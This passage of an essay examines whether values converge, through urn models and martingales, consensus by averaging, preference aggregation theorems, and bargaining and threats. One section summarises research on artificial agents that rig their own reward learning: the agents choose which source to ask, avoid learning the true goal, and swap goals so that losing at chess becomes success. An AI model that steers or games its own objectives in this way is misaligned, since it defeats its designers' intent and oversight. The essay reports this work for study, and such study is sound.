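Each sister's share settles, by Doob's theorem. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the classic result that the limit is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Early evenings matter most, because one new ball changes the share more when the urn holds only a few. If the sisters' choices are independent, the average gap between their shares after n evenings is n/(3(n + 1)), which approaches one third.

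| Evenings | Largest change that the next evening could make | Average gap between the sisters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 9 | 0.076 | 0.300 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.330 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.333 |

Although the sisters began with identical values, followed the same rule and had no reason to object to any step, they have only a 19% chance of ending up within 0.1 of each other.

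The urn also fits a story in which the sisters' tastes never change. When Ann watched the coin of unknown bias, starting from Beta(1, 1), her probability for heads after h heads in n tosses was (h + 1)/(n + 2). This is also the share of red balls after h red draws in n. Pemantle explains that the draws behave exactly like tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random beforehand. Ann's record of evenings is therefore equally probable whether she was gradually discovering a fixed taste or the evenings created it. An experiment could distinguish the two stories. After a month at home with a broken leg, Ann would return to her earlier habits if her taste was fixed, but in the urn model the extra black balls would remain and make her more likely to stay at home.

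Small changes to the rule can lead to very different outcomes. In an urn studied by Bernard Friedman, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Pemantle reports that the share of red then always settles at one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. Both sisters would therefore settle at the same share. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) considers stronger reinforcement than in Pólya's urn and describes a condition under which every draw is eventually the same colour. The condition is met if the probability of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. Each sister would then end up spending every evening the same way, with a one-half chance that the two settle on opposite choices.

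Friedman's urn brings people together because its movement is foreseeable. A sister whose share is 0.9 can predict that it will fall, so she can't be trusting her later values in the sense that Doob's theorem needs. This conflict between trust and a known common destination is general. The present value of a bounded martingale equals the expected value of its limit. Suppose that Ann and Bob both trust their later values, are both certain that they will end up with the same value for the meadow, and have the same credences about what that value will be. Then:

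Ann's value now = expected final value = Bob's value now

If two people each trust their own later values but disagree now, they must have different expectations about where they will end up. Suppose Ann values a meadow at 2 and Bob values it at 8 because they have different credences that it has value of its own, and both expect evidence to settle the matter. Ann trusts her own later opinions, so she expects the final value to be 2 on average. She therefore expects Bob's valuation to fall by 6 on average, while he expects hers to rise by 6.

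### Wandering and drifting for ever

An unbounded martingale need not settle. The simplest example is a random walk, which moves one step up or down with equal probability each time. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill picture moral reflection as a walk that is at least partly random, from a shared starting point. They expect technology to let people wander further apart, since some may stay human while others alter their natures or rely on AI advisers with different personalities.

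Two people who walk at random never settle, but they typically separate much more slowly than the walkers in the essay's other comparison, who set off in slightly different directions and keep going straight. The typical distance between two random walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps. Going from 10 metres of walking to 100 miles therefore multiplies that distance by only about 127, while it multiplies the gap between straight paths by about 16,000.

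Measuring values on a scale with fixed ends keeps them bounded, but they may then stop being a martingale, in which case the theorem still doesn't apply. Suppose that Ann now cares equally about company and solitude, and that each year the ratio between the two weights either doubles or halves, with equal probability. The logarithm of the ratio follows a random walk, which is a martingale. The share of her concern that goes to company stays between 0 and 1, but when it is 2/3, it will be either 4/5 or 1/2 the next year. The average of those is 0.65, so she should expect a slight fall. With probability 1, her share will come close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. Whether she counts as trusting her later values therefore depends on the scale, which is a problem for anyone who doubts that utilities at different times have a common scale.

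Foreseeable drift also removes the guarantee, though the values often settle anyway. Fernando's values might move steadily from charity towards his children and then stop. Doob's theorem still applies to a bounded quantity if a person always expects it to rise or stay level, or always expects it to fall or stay level. Bounded values can keep moving for ever only if the expected drift changes direction repeatedly. For example, someone who loves company every winter and solitude every summer has bounded, entirely predictable values that never settle.

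### Endorsing each step of a cycle

People often approve of a change in their values without satisfying any reflection principle. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, cares only about serious things but would like to care a little more about frivolity, which he could achieve by spending time with his friend Gail. Pettigrew represents this wish with a second-order utility function, which ranks sets of values the way an ordinary utility function ranks outcomes.

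A person with either of two sets of values can prefer to have the other. Pettigrew imagines a person who prefers to be child-free but would rather be someone who prefers parenthood. If they became a parent, they would prefer parenthood but wish that they preferred to be child-free. They would endorse either change beforehand and regret it afterwards, which might lead them to distrust their wishes.

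With three sets of values, even the regret can disappear. Suppose that a woman's values can be ambitious, easygoing or dutiful, and that her second-order utilities depend on which values she has now:

| Her present values | Utility of being ambitious | Utility of being easygoing | Utility of being dutiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Easygoing | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Dutiful | 7 | 1 | 5 |

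While she is ambitious, she would rather be easygoing. Once easygoing, she is glad to have left ambition behind and would rather be dutiful. Once dutiful, she is glad to be no longer easygoing and wants to be ambitious again. Every change looks like an improvement both before and after she makes it, and she can cycle through the three forever. Doob's theorem doesn't apply, because she can predict exactly what she will want next.

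She could escape the cycle by looking further ahead. If she expects to spend equal time with each set of values, the whole cycle is worth (5 + 7 + 1)/3, or about 4.3, by any of the three sets, while staying put is worth 5. She would therefore stop wherever she was when she noticed the pattern. She could also give up her wish for different values. Pettigrew sees no reason why wishes about one's values should take priority over the values themselves, since changing either would resolve a conflict between them. The example shows that approving of every step is not enough to make a person settle, though it doesn't imply that such cycles are common.

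### Steering one's own values

So far, Ann's values have mostly changed in response to events. But people can also choose experiences because of the values those experiences will give them. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this possibility for artificial agents that have to learn their goals while already pursuing them. A reward function scores outcomes, much as a utility function does. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. The expected reward function is then a martingale under every course of action.

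Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks only one parent which to become and adopts whichever goal that parent recommends. Banking offers an easy reward of 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, while medicine offers only 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. The last column of the table adds a sibling who asks the other parent.

| What the parents would say | Can the child steer the expected goal? | Do the siblings end up with the same goal? |
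|---|---|---|
| Mother certainly "banker", father certainly "doctor" | Yes, by choosing whom to ask | Never |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | No | Half the time |
| Both the same, with either answer equally likely | No | Always |

In the first case the child is choosing a goal rather than learning one, which can lead to absurd behaviour. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point under either goal, the child will still ask her, because it will get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored better under both goals. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice if it maximizes its expected reward.

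An agent may also refuse to learn. In one simulation, the agent could work out that both parents would recommend medicine, but as long as it did not ask them, its reward function remained an even mixture of the two goals. It therefore went straight for the banker's money, which it scored at 4.9, although the correct reward was −0.1.

Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that its goal becomes for the other side to win. Each goal keeps a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing at chess is easier than winning. To rule this out, Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter condition, under which the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the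 agent cannot affect. The parents who always agree meet this condition, but those who answer independently do not. Even the stricter condition does not ensure that the siblings will agree, because it allows them to learn different facts, such as what each would enjoy. They are sure to agree only if both are learning the same fact.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Most human lives are like this. Aneri can steer her expected values by choosing a career, and Giang can steer his by choosing friends. If Giang's seriousness is an estimate of what is good, spending time with Gail merely to change it is like asking only the parent whose answer he wants to hear. If it isn't an estimate of anything, he may have no reason to avoid steering it.

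## Reaching a common position by averaging or bargaining

People can also reach a common position without evidence about what is good. They may move towards one another's values out of respect or affection, or keep their own values but agree on what to do.

### Repeated averaging

DeGroot's *Reaching a Consensus* (1974) describes a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with weighted averages of everyone's opinions. Each member chooses how much weight to give each person, including herself, and her weights sum to 1.

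Suppose Ann values the village's old orchard at 0 and Bob values it at 100 on a shared scale. Ann gives Bob's number a weight of 0.3 and her own 0.7. Bob gives Ann's number a weight of 0.2 and his own 0.8. In the first round, Ann moves to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 = 30, and Bob moves to 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80. They then average their new numbers using the same weights.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
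| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 70 | 25 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 65 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 0.1 |

Both numbers tend to 60. We can see why by adding 0.4 times Ann's number to 0.6 times Bob's, which gives 60 in every round. Once the two numbers are equal, they must therefore both be 60. More generally, if Ann gives Bob's number the weight a and he gives hers the weight b:

final value = (b × Ann's starting value + a × Bob's starting value) / (a + b)

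Only the starting values and the weights affect the result. If Ann had started at 50, they would have ended at 80. If she had started at 0 but given Bob's number a weight of only 0.1, they would have ended at 33. A person therefore gets more of what she wants by giving the other person's number less weight. Unlike priors in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the starting values never lose their influence, because no evidence comes in.

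Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give the condition for reaching a consensus from any starting values. If a chain of attention leads from every member to every other, as when Ann listens to Cleo, Cleo to Bob and Bob to Ann, the group always reaches a consensus exactly when the lengths of its loops of attention have no common divisor greater than 1. It is enough for one member to give some weight to her own number, because that creates a loop of length 1. If Ann and Bob each gave all their weight to the other, they would swap 0 and 100 forever. Without the chain, the group may stay divided. If Ann and Bob listen only to themselves and Cleo listens to both, Ann and Bob will keep their starting numbers and Cleo will end up somewhere between them.

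### Why anyone should give weight to another person's values

Another person's belief can be evidence. Suppose the two numbers are Ann's and Bob's separate measurements of how many kilograms of apples the orchard yields. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, and they had no other information, then by Bayes' rule each should average the two measurements, giving more weight to the more precise one. As Golub and Jackson explain, this justifies only the first round of averaging. When Bob moves from 100 to 80, Ann learns how much he trusts her measurement, but nothing new about the apples. If she moves again in response, she counts his measurement twice.

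A large group that makes this mistake can still get close to the truth. Golub and Jackson prove that when everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Suppose 999 villagers each give equal weight to their own estimate and the vicar's, while the vicar gives equal weight to all 1,000 estimates. The vicar's initial estimate then makes up about a third of the final consensus, and would make up about the same share in a village of a million.

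Accuracy is a reason to average values in this way only if values are estimates of something, such as objective utility. Even so, in a 1981 book, the philosopher Lehrer and the mathematician Wagner applied a theory of consensus based on such averaging to ethics and politics as well as science. Their weights represent how much members respect one another. Lehrer argued that refusing to average amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which he considered dogmatic.

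This argument is more persuasive for beliefs than for values. To ignore Bob's estimate of the yield, Ann would have to think his measurement worthless. But she can think Bob perfectly sensible without taking his love of the orchard as a reason to love it herself. She needs some other reason to move towards his position, such as affection for him or a wish not to be at odds with her neighbours. Such reasons also make repeated averaging easier to justify, because if Ann wants to be close to Bob's current position, she has a reason to move again whenever he does. Golub and Jackson note that the same equations can describe people who want to match the behaviour of those around them.

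However, affection doesn't guarantee a consensus. Suppose that in every round Ann applies her weight of 0.7 to her original value of 0 rather than to her latest number, and Bob likewise applies his own weight to his original 100. They will then settle at about 26 and 85. To reach 60, both have to stop giving special weight to what they first wanted, which people may be unwilling to do with their basic values. And if Ann announces 60 to keep the peace but would vote for 0 in a secret ballot, she has accepted a compromise without changing her values.

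### Harsanyi's theorem and Mongin's impossibility

A group can also combine its members' preferences into a decision while everyone's values stay the same. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members agree on the probabilities. Suppose that each member ranks options by expected utility, and so does the group as a whole. Suppose also that the group obeys the Pareto principle, so that it prefers whatever everyone prefers and is indifferent whenever everyone is. Then, apart from an arbitrary constant, the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions:

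U(group) = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + …

If two options give every member the same expected utility, the group must be indifferent between them, so its utility can depend only on the members' utilities. This dependence must be linear because the expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its outcomes.

In the bypass example, at a shared credence of 0.5, building had an expected utility of 2.5 for Ann and −2 for Bob. If their utilities are weighted equally, the total is 0.5 and the group builds, but if Bob's weight is doubled, the total is −1.5 and it doesn't. The theorem does not determine which weights are right. Even equal weights mean little without a way to compare Ann's units of utility with Bob's, which Harsanyi's extended preferences were meant to provide. Pivato and Tchouante report that Harsanyi saw the theorem as a strong argument for utilitarianism. But a utility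 function that represents someone's choices may not measure her well-being, so the sum may not be the total well-being that utilitarians care about.

Harsanyi's result breaks down when people also have different beliefs. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, summarises a theorem that Mongin published in 1995: if members' beliefs differ, no group that ranks options by expected utility can satisfy the Pareto principle. There are exceptions, such as letting one member dictate, but the general difficulty is easy to see. To respect both members' preferences, the group would have to count outcome x in state s as worth

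w₁ × P₁(s) × U₁(x) + w₂ × P₂(s) × U₂(x)

But a group with one set of beliefs and one utility function has to multiply a single probability for s by a single utility for x. A sum of two products does not generally reduce to one product. It does if the members have the same probabilities, which is Harsanyi's case, or the same utilities, or if one of the weights is zero.

The problem remains even if people have less precise beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who may each have several priors instead of one. It combines the Pareto principle with a second condition, that the group ranks one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Under both conditions, the group can respect everyone's preferences only if all its members have the same single prior.

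### Combining beliefs as well as values

One solution is Gilboa and colleagues' weaker Pareto principle, which applies only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante explain that under this principle, the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities.

Dietrich objects that such a group does not update by Bayes' rule, and illustrates this with two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. The first man's credence is 0.85 that he is stronger, 0.05 that the second man is stronger, and 0.10 that they are equally strong but the second man has a better weapon. The second man's credences in the same three possibilities are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both men value winning at 1 and not fighting at 0, but the first values losing at −5 and the second values it at 0. Both want to fight,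 because each expects to win.

They then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon. The table gives the expected utility of a duel before and after this news. Each group gives the two men equal weight.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group that averages probabilities | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group that uses Dietrich's rule | −0.74 | 0.01 |

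Before the news, the averaging group thinks the first man is five times as likely as the second to be the stronger. The news rules out neither possibility, so under Bayes' rule this ratio should stay the same, and a duel should be worth 0.08. But if the group averages the men's updated credences, the ratio falls to 2.6 and a duel is worth −0.19. Whether the group fights therefore depends on whether it combines opinions before or after hearing the news.

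Dietrich's linear-geometric rule adds utilities as Harsanyi does but multiplies probabilities:

group P(s) is proportional to P₁(s)^v₁ × P₂(s)^v₂

The exponents v₁ and v₂ are the members' weights for beliefs, which sum to 1 and may differ from their weights for values. The first man thinks he is 17 times as likely as his opponent to be the stronger one, and the second thinks they are equally likely to be. With equal weights, the group's ratio is √17, or about 4.1. The news does not change either man's ratio, so it does not change the group's. Dietrich proves that, when there are more than two states, only rules of this form meet four conditions: the group maximizes expected utility, it updates by Bayes' rule, small changes in members' preferences never cause jumps in the group's, and the Pareto principle holds whenever members share all their beliefs.

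One drawback of the rule is that the group in the table at first refuses a duel that both men want. Another is that if a member with some weight gives a state probability zero, the group must do the same, so one closed-minded person can prevent everyone from learning. Pivato and Tchouante object more broadly that deciding what a group should believe is a problem about evidence, while deciding how much each person's interests count is an ethical problem, and they see no reason why one theorem should solve both. This seems right, because the best way to combine flood forecasts may depend on whether the forecasters used the same data, which has no bearing on how to weigh their interests in the valley.

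### Bargains between people with different beliefs

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, takes the opposite approach, keeping the Pareto principle and dropping the requirement that the group have a single set of beliefs. The paper considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a household robot, who want a machine to act for both. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs.

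Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe two people whose robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares about its colour. One is 90% sure that the cake is red, and the other is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets a value of 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

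A robot that maximized a sum of utilities with fixed weights could not follow this policy, because the colour would make no difference to the sum. Instead, the weights have to change with what the robot sees. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes w₁ × EU₁ + w₂ × EU₂ for some starting weights, where each party calculates expected utility from its own beliefs. If we divide each expected utility into the contributions of the possible observations, each contribution contains the probability that the party gave to that observation. After the robot has made its observations, therefore:

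party i's weight is proportional to wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with parties in place of hypotheses. If the two people start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the first person the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's theorem.

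The ratio of the weights is multiplied by the same likelihood ratio used to explain the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights and their machine observes tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. With the Beta priors from the earlier example, the ratio of Bob's likelihood to Ann's settles at about 0.81, so Ann ends up with about 55% of the weight and Bob with 45%. But suppose Ann is certain the bias is 0.5 and Bob is certain it is 0.6, so that their priors are incompatible. Ann's share is then about 12% after 100 tosses and about two billionths after 1,000. By that point her values have almost no effect on what the machine does, even though she was wrong only about the coin.

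Ann would have agreed to this policy in advance because she expected her share to grow. An observer might call that agreement spurious, since it depended on conflicting beliefs. Critch's result can still be right as a prediction of what people would sign, but it is less convincing as an account of what would be fair, especially if some of the people affected had little opportunity to learn how coins behave.

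### Acting as if values were shared

Critch also proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it would be the best policy for a certain imaginary agent. This agent is unsure whether the world works as Ann believes or as Bob believes, and it wants what Ann wants in the first case and what Bob wants in the second. One might conclude that people who negotiate until they have nothing left to gain will act as if they had one prior and one set of preferences, and that bargaining can therefore make their values converge.

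The conclusion about conduct is reasonable if people can make binding agreements and bargaining costs nothing. But Ann and Bob don't share the imaginary agent's preferences, and they don't have to acquire them. Suppose Ann agrees to help pay for the orchard, and Bob agrees to help pay for a playground. They now support the same two projects. If Bob moves away and releases Ann from the agreement, she will stop paying for the orchard, but she would continue if she had come to value it as he does. Similarly, when the cake turns out to be red, the person who bet on green would rather split it. Only the robot's commitment prevents this, and it would be unnecessary if both people wanted the same outcome.

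Two sides can reach a bargain even if neither sees any merit in the other's aims. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a struggle for control of the future between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who would remove most of them to prevent animals from suffering. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so each can expect 50 if they fight. They could instead agree to keep the large animals and the variety of species that the ecologists care about most, while eliminating much of the suffering. If each side values this compromise at 60, both should accept it.

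The terms of such a deal depend on power. Tomasik suggests that each side's share should roughly match its chance of winning a fight, whatever the merits of its values. Some people would rather fight than make a deal. If someone's utility is proportional to the square of the resources she controls, half of the resources are worth only a quarter as much to her as all of them, so she prefers an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Other people have values they consider sacred, and offering them money can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value.

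### Moral trade and threats

A moral trade is a voluntary exchange that at least one side makes to improve the world by its own standards. Tomasik cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities campaigning for and against gun control could each redirect some of their spending to a cause that both support. The balance between the campaigns might stay the same, while the shared cause would gain.

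In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that trades could let people with different values each get most of what they want. One group might want a pleasant society in our galaxy, while another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took the other galaxies, both might consider the result nearly ideal. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could also create a society whose members have both.

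Having similar values does not always make trade easier. In one of the essay's examples, two people care most about worship, but of different gods, and a third cares mostly about the environment. Either worshipper probably has more to gain from a deal with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no act of worship can serve both gods. So people whose values became more similar, but not identical, might find it harder to reach a bargain.

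Threats are a more serious problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone who does not care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. Whether or not the victim gives in, the world is probably worse by the victim's standards than if the person making the threat had never existed.

A threat can change a bargain even if nobody carries it out. A standard rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose that Ann and Bob are dividing 100 units of money, that each values every unit equally, and that neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Under Nash's rule each gets 50. Now suppose Ann can commit herself to cutting down an orchard if there is no deal, which would cost Bob the equivalent of 40 units and cost her nothing. The rule then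 gives Ann 70 and Bob 30, because that split makes each of them 70 units better off than having no deal. Bob gets 20 units less than he would have without the threat, even though the orchard is not cut down.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, but they think even a small risk that people will carry out threats could greatly reduce the value of a future built on bargaining, especially if bad outcomes matter more than good ones. They also suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who do make them. A legal system might prevent this, but they are not sure everyone would agree to one or that it would last. Without such protection, Bob would do better to hide how much he loves the orchard, since Ann's threat works only because she knows this.
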